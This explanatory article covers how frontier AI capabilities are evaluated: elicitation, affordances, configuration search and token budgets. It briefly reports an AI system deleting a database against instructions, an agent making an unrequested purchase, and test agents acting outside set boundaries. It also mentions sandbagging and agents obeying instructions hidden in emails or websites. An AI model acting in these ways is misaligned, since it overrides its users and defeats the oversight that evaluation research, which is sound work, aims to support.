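# Finding out what frontier AI systems can do, as a basis for safety claims

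## What does it mean to say that an AI system can do something?

Capability evaluation means testing an artificial intelligence (AI) system to find out what it can do. The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, run such tests, as do government institutes and independent research groups. Some tests measure useful skills, such as mathematics or programming. Others look for abilities that could do serious damage, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. If the tests don't find a dangerous ability, the developer may cite that result as a reason to believe the system is safe. The strength of that reason depends on the quality of the tests and on what "can" means when applied to software.

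### Models and systems

A model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose internal numbers (its weights) developers set by training it on huge amounts of text and other data. A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text. The prompt holds the user's request and often standing instructions from the developer. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a chosen set of examples or rewards. Unlike a new prompt, it changes the weights.

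People almost always use a model as part of a system, which combines the model with instructions, tools, memory, safeguards and permissions. A tool is something the model can use while it works, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. A scaffold is software around the model that lets it work in steps, call tools and manage long tasks, typically by including the result of each step in the next prompt.

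These additions change what the system can do. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues), a proposal from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, describes a model with no hacking skill whose standing instructions happen to include documentation for hacking software. Language models can pick up a skill from text in the prompt, so the system may be able to hack even though the model alone could not.

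A safeguard is a measure that stops a system from using or offering an ability it has. The most familiar is refusal, where developers train the model to decline harmful requests. Another is a filter, a separate program that blocks harmful prompts or answers. Both make it harder for testers to find out what the system could do without them, so some developers test a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues for testing without safeguards even where attackers are extremely unlikely to get past them, because the results help people prepare for the worst case.

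### Doing, tending and being able

Suppose a museum's ticketing program prints the wrong date on tickets sold after midnight, and someone wants an AI system to repair it. They ask the system, which has never seen the program before, to "sort out the date problem". In response to this one instruction, it writes a page of sensible advice about time zones and doesn't open any files.

Now suppose the museum's staff send it hundreds of such requests over a year, worded however they like. It gives advice in seven cases out of ten and edits the code in the rest. That pattern is its propensity, what it tends to do in ordinary use. Finally, an engineer gives it a way to run the program, tells it to reproduce the fault before changing anything, and lets it work for an hour. Under those conditions it repairs nine faults out of ten, which is evidence of its capability. The weights have not changed, but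 a tester who had stopped at the page of advice would have reported that the system could not repair unfamiliar software.

The engineer's work is called elicitation, which means bringing out a system's best performance on a task through prompting, tools, computing effort or training. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) define a capability as what a system can do when "optimally elicited and sufficiently resourced", and they warn that this may be very different from what it achieves in realistic conditions. Researchers have put less effort into measuring propensity, though that is changing. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) released scoring guides and test questions for 28 propensities, including risk aversion and the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge.

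The two quantities behave differently even on paper. In item response theory, the standard mathematics of exam scoring, the chance of success on a task is

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $\theta$ is the test taker's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the task and $a$ how sharply the chance rises around that difficulty. At $\theta = b$ the chance is one half, and more ability never hurts. More of a propensity often does. Take a choice between a sure 10 dollars, an even chance of 30 and a 1% chance of 500. On average these are worth 10, 15 and 5 dollars, so a very timid chooser and a reckless one both miss the best option. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore multiply two such curves together:

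$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta)).$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the lower and upper edges of the band in which it helps, and $A$ scales the peak to 1. $a$ is also made sharper when the band is narrow. If $b_u$ goes to infinity, meaning the tendency can never be too strong, the formula reduces to the one for ability.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested this by using prompts to push six families of language models towards one extreme or the other of four tendencies. They used easy questions so that lack of ability could not explain a wrong answer. Tendencies estimated on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others, and tendencies and abilities together predicted results better than either did alone. Someone measuring ability must instead rule out tendency as the reason for a failure. Many existing tests do neither and, as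 Romero-Alvarado and colleagues complain, combine tendency, ability and refusal in one score.

An ability in this sense does not depend on instructions. The ticketing system could have repaired the fault on the day it only gave advice, because a badly worded request does not remove a skill. Stix and colleagues describe two incidents in which a system used an ability that nobody had asked it to use. An AI system deleted an entire database after its user had told it not to modify the code. OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option, even though OpenAI had trained it to ask for consent before irreversible steps such as purchases. A list of what systems do on request would omit both actions, although the systems were clearly able to perform them.

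### Success when the model "tries"

If ability is separate from tendency, a definition of ability needs a way to exclude tendency. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, borrow one from the philosophy of human action. On their account, roughly, a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

They get there by criticising a naive test, in which the tester asks a model one question and infers from the answer whether it has the ability. Their running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. One correct verdict could be luck, and one wrong verdict could come from poor lighting or distraction, even if he has the skill. Even a long run of correct verdicts might prove nothing, because Kevin may have seen these vases before and memorised the labels, or he may be sorting them by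 wear, which happens to match the forgeries in this batch.

Each of these has a counterpart in machines. A program that picks its words at random has a tiny chance of producing any given correct answer. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but McCoy and colleagues showed in 2019 that simple rules of thumb could largely account for the score. One such rule was to accept a conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. BERT scored lower on examples designed so that these rules would give the wrong answer. GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known set of questions about cause and effect.

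Harding and Sharadin therefore propose that a model can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which, across a range of test questions, it reliably succeeds at X when it tries to. A model is "trying" to do X, in their sense, when aiming at X is the best explanation of its output. The term does not imply that the model wants or intends anything.

They suggest a behavioural check for whether a model is trying to do a task. Its output should change when something that matters to the task changes, and stay the same when something irrelevant changes. A model that is adding 23 and 34 should give a new answer when 23 becomes 24, and the same answer when "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model that has been told to output 57 whatever the question also gets the original sum right, but it fails the check because it still outputs 57 when 23 becomes 24. For the ticketing program,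 one could plant a different fault and see whether the repair changes, then rename the museum and see whether the repair stays the same.

The check is hard to apply to a task such as translation, where nearly every change of wording matters and almost nothing is left to hold constant. A model's behaviour can also fit several explanations, and Harding and Sharadin accept that testers may have to look inside the model to choose between them. They leave open what the right check would be for models that work as parts of larger systems, which include most of the agents that developers now want to test. The check would also have to detect sandbagging, in which a system underperforms on purpose and hides that it is not trying.

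Harding and Sharadin don't say how often a model must succeed to count as reliable, and probably no single number would suit every skill. Occasional success is weak evidence of most skills, but for some harmful ones, a single situation in which the model does the harmful thing may be enough to worry about. Their definition does change how to calculate a score. Suppose a model faces a hundred questions, refuses sixty and answers thirty of the other forty correctly. Its score is 30%, but it succeeds 75% of the time when it tries, and the second figure is the relevant one for ability. Harding and Sharadin would have testers discard the sixty refusals, but they caution that the more outputs testers discard, the weaker the conclusions the remaining outputs can support.

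The tester must still choose the background conditions, such as the wording of the prompt, the method of choosing each word of the output, and the tools and time available. The definition requires only that *some* set of conditions work, so the tester may search for the most favourable one. This search should be done separately for each model, because different models respond to different prompts. The clause about trying rules out a prompt that contains the answer, since copying then explains the output better than solving does.

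This account helps explain the effects of several familiar techniques. Showing a model a few worked examples makes it more likely, among other things, to try the intended task. Telling it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed when it tries. Refusal training mostly reduces how often a model tries harmful tasks and leaves its ability to do them unchanged, which would explain why clever prompts or a little fine-tuning can bring the behaviour back. A perfect filter would mask the ability, so that the system on sale could not produce the harmful output even though the model inside it still could.

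Harding and Sharadin raise a hard case for their own account. Suppose refusal training were so thorough that no prompt could get the model to try. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that the training had removed the ability. One possible fix is to count only actions that are practically open to the model, and to measure that by how probable the relevant outputs are. The drawback is that ability becomes a matter of degree and diminishes as it gets harder to elicit. That seems acceptable for safety purposes, since what matters is whether anyone could elicit the ability with the effort they are likely to put in.

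### What the surroundings allow

Sharkey and colleagues address the same problem by looking at the system's environment. Their key term is affordance, which means a resource or opportunity for affecting the world that is available to a system, such as internet access or the ability to run code. They sort a system's capabilities by how many affordances one assumes it has.

| Term | What it covers | Their example |
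|---|---|---|
| Contextual capabilities | What the system could do right now, with the affordances it has | A system without internet access cannot browse the web |
| Reachable capabilities | All of that, plus what it could do with affordances it could obtain from where it is | A model that cannot add six-digit numbers can do so if it can browse its way to an online calculator |
| Absolute capabilities | What it could do given any hypothetical set of affordances | A chatbot in cold storage still has the absolute capability to chat |

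If the museum's system can read the ticketing code but not run it, proposing a repair is a contextual capability but testing the repair is not. If the system can also write to an administrator who would grant it an account on the server, testing the repair is a reachable capability. Giving a system new affordances expands its contextual and reachable capabilities but not its absolute ones. By contrast, a model training on a fixed body of text can do almost nothing in its present surroundings, while its absolute capabilities may be growing fast.

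Reachable capabilities matter most for safety, because a tester who looks only at a system's present surroundings will miss them. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a very capable system that can only talk to researchers through a terminal. It can do little unless it can persuade them to connect it to the internet. Permissions, meaning what a system has authority to do with its affordances, further limit what it can do. Stix and colleagues give the example of a system that has the technical access to read a social media site but lacks permission to post on it.

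The absolute set is hard to pin down. If borrowing a calculator counts towards the ability to add, then hiring an expert should count towards whatever the expert can do. The definition doesn't limit what one may hypothetically give the system, so no programme of tests could cover the whole set.

The two accounts also disagree about prompts. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its core mathematical function and treat the prompt as a background condition, so a better prompt reveals an ability the model already had. Sharkey and colleagues count standing prompts and attached databases as parts of the system, so changing them can change its absolute capabilities. Either convention works, but "it cannot do this" means different things under each. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, therefore say that an evaluation should specify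 which version of which system it tested, whether anyone had fine-tuned it, how the testers accessed it, and what settings, tools and computing budget it had. A configuration is one full set of such conditions, including the prompt, the scaffold and the number of attempts.

### The inability claim

A developer makes an inability claim when it argues that a system is safe in some respect because it lacks the capability to cause the relevant harm. The developer could instead argue that the system has the capability but that safeguards prevent the harm. Inability claims can be an important part of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They are attractive because developers don't need safeguards against something a system cannot do.

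An AI system has an ability if it reliably succeeds at the task in at least one configuration. It lacks the ability only if it would not do so in any configuration that users, attackers or the system itself could bring about. Testers try only a handful of these. Reliable success in one establishes the ability, however often the system fails in others, but failure in every configuration tested leaves open whether it would succeed in an untested one. Sharkey and colleagues write that behavioural tests can therefore show that something is among a system's absolute capabilities but "cannot conclusively show" that it is not. By October 2026, *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) had described it as a commonplace that tests give only a lower bound on capability, quoting Barnett and Thiergart, who made the point in 2024.

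A single correct answer can be luck, and a high score can come from memorisation, as with Kevin and his vases. To show that a system can do something, a success must be repeatable, in a configuration where the testers have ruled out coincidence. Even then, it establishes only the ability they tested, which may not be enough to cause the harm they had in mind.

That last gap underlies Righetti's view, reported in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), that a model which fails a test for a dangerous capability is likely to be safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is a long way from helping a non-expert build a weapon. This is compatible with the asymmetry, though it seems to reverse it, because Righetti is talking about what is likely and about harm, while the asymmetry concerns what is proved and about ability.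 A system that cannot manage the easy parts of a task after a determined attempt to help it probably cannot manage the whole. If it fails after one badly worded request, as with the museum's tickets, that is hardly evidence that it lacks the ability.

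## How do evaluators map the actions open to a system?

When asked to "sort out the date problem", the museum's AI system only gave advice, but it repaired most faults once an engineer let it run the ticketing program. To argue that a system cannot do something, testers need to know which conditions could make that kind of difference. Before testing, they therefore make one list of the settings that they or other people could change and another of the actions that the system's surroundings allow.

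### What testers write down first

A test result belongs to the configuration that produced it. Changing any of these nine factors gives a new configuration.

| Factor | What to record | In the museum's case |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Name, version and date | Last month's release or this month's |
| Prompt | Standing instructions, wording of the task, worked examples | "Sort out the date problem", or "reproduce the fault first" |
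| Tools | Each tool, and whether it is on | A code editor, a way to run the program |
| Permissions | What the system may do with each tool, and when a person must approve | It may read the ticketing code but not change it |
| Memory | What the system keeps between steps and sessions | Notes on earlier repairs |
| Computing budget | Limits on text, tool calls and time | One hour per fault |
| Attempts | Tries per task, and how someone picks the final answer | Five tries, from which an engineer keeps the best |
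| Added training | Any fine-tuning, and on what examples | Fine-tuning on past repairs |
| Outside contact | Other AI systems and people it can reach | An administrator who could grant it a server account |

Some of these factors contain smaller settings. Carro and colleagues include the temperature, which controls how random each word choice is, and how the model is accessed. A model can behave differently through a developer's programming interface than through a consumer app, because the app may add its own instructions and filters. Carro and colleagues also distinguish tasks that take a single reply from those that take many exchanges, and tasks where the system plans its own steps from those where a person dictates them.

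Evaluators can easily overlook permissions, because a list of tools looks complete without them. *Agentao* (2026), a design for software that runs tool-using agents, offers four permission modes over the same tools. In read-only mode, the system can look and search but change nothing. In plan mode, it can also plan a course of action but still cannot write to files or to its own memory. A third mode allows edits within one project, blocks destructive commands, and asks the user before broad network actions or commands to the operating system. Full access allows all ordinary actions but keeps checks on the riskiest. A tester who ran the museum's system in read-only mode would not learn whether it can carry out a repair. In the third mode, the result would depend partly on how often the user approved the system's requests.

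### The configuration set

Let $p(t,c)$ be the chance that a system succeeds at task $t$ in configuration $c$, and let $S$ be the set of configurations that the safety claim covers. The relevant quantity is the chance of success in the best of them:

$$R(t) = \max_{c \in S} p(t,c).$$

The formula takes the maximum rather than the average because one effective configuration is enough to cause harm. If a system always fails in 99 configurations and succeeds 90% of the time in the hundredth, its average success rate is only 0.9%, but anyone who finds the hundredth configuration has a system that usually works.

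$R$ can only grow, or stay the same, as $S$ grows. Suppose someone adds configurations to $S$ to make a larger set $S'$. The best configuration in $S$ is still available in $S'$, so

$$\max_{c \in S'} p(t,c) \;\ge\; \max_{c \in S} p(t,c).$$

The same reasoning applies to incomplete testing. If testers try only a part $T$ of $S$, then

$$\max_{c \in T} p(t,c) \;\le\; R(t).$$

The two sides are equal only if $T$ contains a best configuration, and evaluators cannot tell from the test results alone whether it does. Testing part of $S$ therefore gives only a lower bound on $R$.

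A new tool can make a system worse at a task, for instance by distracting it. But $R$ does not fall as long as people can switch the tool off, because the old configuration remains in $S$.

The lower bound holds for true success rates, but testers only have estimates from a limited number of runs. If they run 100 configurations ten times each, and each configuration has a true success rate of 10%, there is about a 72% chance that at least one will succeed four or more times by luck, and so appear to have a success rate of at least 40%. Testers can correct for this by rerunning the configuration that appeared best and estimating its success rate from the new runs alone.

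What belongs in $S$ depends on the claim. For a chatbot on the developer's own servers, $S$ might cover every prompt a user could write and every tool the product offers. If the developer publishes the weights, $S$ also has to include any fine-tuning anyone could do and any new scaffold they could build around the model. $S$ should also include configurations the system could bring about itself.

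A claim can therefore become outdated without any change to the model. Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit before any decision that expands a system's affordances, including a wider release. They suggest releasing a system in stages, with trusted evaluators getting access before the public does. They argue that even a new standing prompt could justify auditing a deployed system again.

### Choosing among 2,304 configurations

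A short list of options quickly produces a large $S$. With six prompts, five tools that can each be on or off, four computing budgets and three model versions, there are

$$6 \times 2^5 \times 4 \times 3 = 2{,}304$$

configurations. If testers ran 20 tasks ten times in each, they would need 460,800 runs. Four permission modes would quadruple that number. Free-form prompts and fine-tuning cannot be counted in this way at all, since there is no end to the possible wordings or training examples.

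Evaluators begin with the configuration they expect to be strongest. In this example, that might be the newest model with all five tools, the largest budget and the prompt that worked best on practice tasks. They then change one factor at a time. There are five other prompts, five tools to switch off, three other budgets and two other model versions, which makes 15 changes. Including the starting point, they test 16 configurations, or 0.7% of the total.

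The starting point matters because some changes only help in combination. Suppose the museum's system almost never repairs a fault when it has a vague prompt and no way to run the program. Telling it to reproduce the fault first doesn't help if it can't run anything, and letting it run the program doesn't help much if it never tries to. A tester who started with neither change and added one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Starting with both in place and removing one at a time would show that both do.

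The first guess about the strongest configuration can still be wrong. If one of the 15 changes raises the score, testers can use the changed configuration as their new starting point and repeat the process. They can also test promising combinations, such as two changes that each helped a little. Testing all 91 configurations that differ from the original starting point in exactly two factors would bring the total to 107, still less than 5% of the set. Combinations of three or more changes would remain mostly untested, and a system might succeed only in one of those.

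Picking configurations at random avoids relying on the testers' guesses, but it is inefficient when good configurations are rare. If 23 of the 2,304 work, a random sample of 100 will miss all of them about 36% of the time. Random sampling is more useful for checking a search guided by judgement than for replacing it.

### Listing what a system could do with its tools

Listing tools and permissions as "on" or "off" is also too coarse, because one tool can allow many actions. Stix and colleagues include a checklist for examining them in more detail in their playbook on loss of control, meaning situations in which people can no longer direct or contain an AI system. Researchers disagree about which abilities would lead to loss of control, so the playbook concentrates on factors outside the model: its affordances, its permissions and its deployment context, which covers what people use the system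 for and where.

For every affordance and permission, the deployer uses the checklist to consider whether the task needs it, what unwanted behaviour it would make possible given the system's abilities, and whether the system could manipulate a user into granting more. Stix and colleagues use an assistant that manages a personal email inbox as a worked example. It starts with four affordances: the email infrastructure, a readable calendar, the internet and the user's files. It also has permission to read, send and delete emails and to download attachments.

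Two of these turn out to be unnecessary. The assistant can answer emails without browsing the internet, and it can archive messages without deleting them. The others carry risks that tighter limits could reduce:

| What the assistant has | What it could do | A tighter limit |
|---|---|---|
| Access to all files | Attach a confidential file to an email | One folder that only the user can fill |
| The whole inbox | Reveal one person's messages to another | Only the current email thread |
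| Full calendar entries | Reveal private appointments | Only free and busy times |
| Any attachment | Download malware | Only certain file types, up to a set size |

Stix and colleagues designed the checklist to help people restrict systems, but testers can also use it to choose configurations. They could test the assistant with access to all files and then with access to only one folder, and check whether it can still reach a file outside that folder. The worked example leaves out attackers who hide instructions for the assistant in an email. If a safety claim covers malicious senders, $S$ has to include such emails. Stix and colleagues also warn in the playbook that a system with permission to run arbitrary code can do so without its user's knowledge, and in that case nobody can list every possible action in advance. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development*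 (2026) focuses on AI companies that use AI systems to automate their own research.

In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) organise their list of capabilities by type of action. Two of them work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. Their Agentic Risk and Capability Framework is for organisations that oversee many agents. It covers an agent's components (the model, tools, instructions and memory), the design of the wider system, and 13 capabilities in three groups.

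| Group | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Cognitive | Planning and managing goals; delegating to other agents; choosing tools |
| Interaction | Conversing with people; handling images, audio and video; publishing official communications; making business transactions; searching the internet; operating a computer by mouse and keyboard; using other programming interfaces |
| Operational | Running code; managing files and data; managing computer systems |

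Evaluators prefer actions to tools as the unit of analysis because the two don't correspond one to one. Several products let an agent search the web, so a list of tools would include the same action several times. A single connection to GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, lets an agent both read proposed changes and submit new code, so the list would combine two different actions in one entry. It would also go out of date quickly as new tools appear.

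Khoo and colleagues use "capability" for an action that a system can carry out on its own with the tools and resources it has. An entry such as "running code" identifies something to test but doesn't show how often the code works, so $p(t,c)$ remains unknown. The framework then links each entry to possible failures. For example, an agent that manages data might overwhelm a database with repeated queries, and one that searches the internet might follow malicious instructions on a website.

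Lists like these usually describe the actions designers meant to allow, which can differ from those a system can actually take. A report by the outside evaluator METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), concerns a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's test agents acted outside the boundary their evaluators had set.

### When harmless parts combine

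The email assistant can leak a confidential file only if it has both access to the file and a way to send it. A tester who checked the two separately would find no leak. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves more generally that parts that cannot reach a forbidden outcome alone may reach it together.

In Spera's model, a system starts with a set of capabilities $A$, and each rule adds a capability if the system already has all the ones the rule requires. The closure of $A$, written $\mathrm{cl}(A)$, is the set of capabilities the system has once the rules add nothing new. $A$ is safe if $\mathrm{cl}(A)$ contains no forbidden capability.

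The smallest example has three capabilities, $u_1$, $u_2$ and $f$, of which only $f$ is forbidden. There is one rule, which says that $u_1$ and $u_2$ together unlock $f$. Then

$$\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}, \qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\},$$

$$\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1,u_2\}) = \{u_1,u_2,f\}.$$

The first two sets are safe, but their combination is not. For the email assistant, $u_1$ could be reading confidential files, $u_2$ sending emails, and $f$ sending a confidential file to a stranger. This could not happen if every rule had only one input, because anything reachable from the combined set would trace back to a single starting capability, and the set containing that capability could reach it alone.

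The proof is deliberately simple, and Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied similar combinations for decades. But it shows that testers can't infer that a system is safe just because each of its parts passed a test. In terms of $R$, results from testing one tool at a time put no upper limit on what happens with two.

In one of Spera's examples, a travel agent starts with two capabilities, reading a customer's request and looking up the customer's profile. Applying the model's rules step by step gives it twelve, including booking flights and selling insurance. The same calculation shows which rules lack just one input, and so which single additions would give the agent a new capability. Testers could prioritize configurations with those additions.

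The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Testers have to know the rules beforehand, though the rules are often what they are trying to find out. The theorem also assumes that a system never loses a capability, whereas a real password might expire. Finally, it assumes that a rule always works when its inputs are present, but a real model with file access and email might fail to combine them, or do so only one time in fifty. Spera leaves the version with probabilities to future work. The theorem shows that safe parts can form a dangerous combination, but not how likely a system is to use it.

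Spera also found that 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks from two public collections included a step that needed several capabilities at once (47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench). An automatic rule identified many of these cases. Two people checked a tenth of the sample and their labels agreed well, but the rule could still overcount or undercount, and results from two further collections were pending. The figure suggests that testing tools separately would miss a lot of what agents do, but it does not measure how many of the combinations are dangerous.

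### Searching for abilities nobody listed

Testers can estimate $R(t)$ only for tasks that someone has thought of. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) use one model, the "scientist", to invent tasks for another, the "subject". The same model can fill both roles.

The process starts with an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting. In each round, the scientist receives a random sample from the archive and proposes a new family of tasks, written as code with instructions and a way to score the answers. It checks the proposal for mistakes and adjusts the difficulty to suit the subject. The program finds the most similar tasks in the archive, and the scientist discards the proposal if it isn't "interestingly new" by comparison. Otherwise, the subject attempts the tasks several times, reasoning step by step. Code scores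 the tasks with a single correct answer, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, judges the rest. Tasks that the subject consistently solves enter the archive as capabilities, and those it consistently fails enter as failures.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 clusters, at about 10 cents per task. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues that Lu and colleagues could not find online, but it failed at tasks that look trivial. When told to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each one and replace "dog" with "cat", it did the first two but did not replace "dog".

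Human reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their verdicts on the answers mostly matched the automatic judge's, with an F1 score of 0.86. (F1 combines the share of the judge's passes that people accepted with the share of people's passes that the judge also passed, and 1 is perfect.) The judge passed slightly too many answers, and agreement was lower on very difficult tasks. That is a serious weakness for safety testing, where the hardest tasks are often the ones that matter. Even one of the highlighted successes is doubtful. The task was to describe a solid from three views, but read literally, the front view makes it seven units tall and the side view makes it five.

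The search was also far from complete, since about 20% of new proposals still passed the novelty test after 5,000 rounds. Repeated runs gave similar collections of tasks, but that may only be because the same scientist misses the same kinds of task each time. When Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from Anthropic, was the scientist instead, it found 2,873 tasks for GPT-4o in 46 clusters, including kinds that GPT-4o had not proposed for itself. Lu and colleagues suggest using several scientists for this reason and recommend the method as an addition to existing safety tests.

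The experiments covered only text tasks with a single reply, so they did not test what an agent could do with tools over many steps. The search varied the task $t$ widely but kept the configuration $c$ almost fixed, with only light elicitation through step-by-step reasoning. A success in the archive can alert testers to an ability they had not considered, but a failure is weak evidence about what the system can do in other configurations.

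## How much do prompts, tools and computing effort change what a test finds?

Changing one part of a configuration sometimes triples a model's score and sometimes has no effect. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test found and the performance that more elicitation would have reached. Nobody can measure the full gap, but it is at least as large as any real improvement on the original score.

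### Larger token budgets

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Evaluators usually end a run once it has used a fixed number of tokens, called its token budget. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier systems, found that success on a set of narrow cybersecurity tasks rose steadily with the budget. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. A longer exercise would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million.

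AISI also expressed the effect as a change in the 80% time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human time) that a model has an 80% chance of completing. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The upward trend in horizons across models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

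Time horizons are imprecise. METR (2026) estimated in March that, on its own software tasks, other reasonable statistical fits could raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to a factor of two. The choice of tasks often adds uncertainty of a factor of two in either direction. Neither effect is large enough to explain a sevenfold change.

Extra tokens help partly because they pay for more steps. A system repairing the museum's ticketing program can run it, see that the repair failed and try something else, but only if some of its budget is left. Long tasks also need more steps even when nothing goes wrong. AISI took the cheapest successful run on each of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks and found roughly that

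$$\text{tokens needed} \propto (\text{human time})^{\beta}, \qquad \beta \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.0.$$

A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. AISI also gives a rule of thumb of thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's, but this rises much faster than the formula, so it can only be a rough guide. Individual tasks vary a lot around the trend, and AISI has checked it only in these two fields. If the trend holds, a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and a failure on one of them may only mean that the model ran out of tokens.

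### Six models on five benchmarks

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) studied the same question outside cybersecurity. It tested three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Every model had the same prompts, token budgets and scaffold, which was a plain ReAct loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting.

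Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, well above what published tests usually allow. When the text of a run grew too long for the model to take in at once, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary, a technique called compaction. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but a separate program ended the run if the model kept giving the same answer.

To draw a curve of score against budget, McFadyen and colleagues recorded the best score $s_i$ that each run reached and the number of tokens $\kappa_i$ it had used when it first got there. The average score at budget $t$ over $N$ runs is then

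$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t),$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$ is 1 if the run had reached its best score by then and 0 otherwise. With one correct answer after 400,000 tokens, a run adds nothing to the curve at 300,000 and a full success at 500,000.

The table gives average gains in percentage points, except for the HealthBench budget gain, which is on that benchmark's own scale. In the last column, ten independent runs split the token budget of a single run.

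| Benchmark | Larger budget than usual | More than one answer per run | Ten short runs instead of one long one |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (12 hard mathematics problems) | +11.7 (1M to 10M tokens) | +6.4 | +2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | +11.9 (64,000 to 5M) | +17.3 | +18.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | +0.3 (16,000 to 10M) | +14.2 | +28.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | +0.3 (16M to 30M) | +14.4 | +2.8 |
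| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | +1.3 (7.3M to 10M) | +10.4 | +6.3 |

The gains in different columns can't be added together, because submitting another answer also uses tokens. The gains also depend on the starting point. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. These benchmarks seem to gain almost nothing from a larger budget only because published tests of them already allow millions of tokens.

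### Where the curves level off

McFadyen and colleagues judged whether a curve had levelled off by its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

$$g = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}.$$

Here $y$ is the score in percent and the cap is the largest budget they tested. Dividing by $\log_{10} 2$, about 0.3, converts the gain from a doubling into the expected gain from a tenfold increase. They counted growth as weak if $g$ was below one percentage point. If a score rose from 60% to 60.6% over the last doubling, $g$ would be about 2, which would count as continued growth.

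By this measure, all six models levelled off on HealthBench within its usual budget of 16,000 tokens, but were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. All ten models tested on AISI's set of narrow cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even these unusually large budgets gave only a lower bound on what the models can do.

A curve can flatten for different reasons. On the 20-hour cyber exercise, the curves for the oldest and newest of five models both levelled off. The oldest had probably reached the limit of its ability, while the newest had completed most of the exercise.

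McFadyen and colleagues took the small-budget scores in their curves from the early parts of long runs, rather than from separate short runs. In a note on ways of measuring ability, METR (2026) points out that the two are comparable only if a system works the same way whatever budget it expects. A person with a day to finish a job plans differently from a person with a week. METR recommends telling systems their budget and how they will be scored, though it is unclear how much difference this makes.

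### Trying again

A fresh run draws again from the same distribution of possible attempts, which helps when an early mistake would otherwise lead the system to take a wrong approach. Splitting the budget into ten runs raised the average chance of at least one success from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath.

Whether several short runs do better than one long run depends on how much work a single attempt needs. Ten short runs overtook one long run at a total of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam, but not until 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Suppose a fault in the ticketing program takes about a million tokens to repair. Ten runs of 200,000 tokens would probably all fail, while one run using the same total of two million would have a good chance of repairing it.

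*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (2026) finds that successful runs at the same task tend to need similar numbers of tokens, at least on a logarithmic scale. Runs that stop far short of that number rarely succeed, so evaluators can't replace a long run with many short ones.

HealthBench shows the reverse. Longer runs added almost nothing to the success rate, but ten fresh runs raised it from 50.1% to 78.4%. Someone who had looked only at the longer runs would have concluded that the models were at their limit.

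In these figures, a success means that at least one of the answers was good enough, but in real use somebody or something has to pick out the good one. METR's note quotes two earlier findings. The success rate of AlphaCode, DeepMind's programming system, rose from close to 0% with a single try to over 15% with a thousand tries and over 30% with a million. Brown and colleagues (2024) found that the share of problems solved by at least one attempt kept growing as the number of attempts increased over four orders of magnitude. But where no automatic checker existed, common ways of choosing an answer, such as taking the most frequent one, stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

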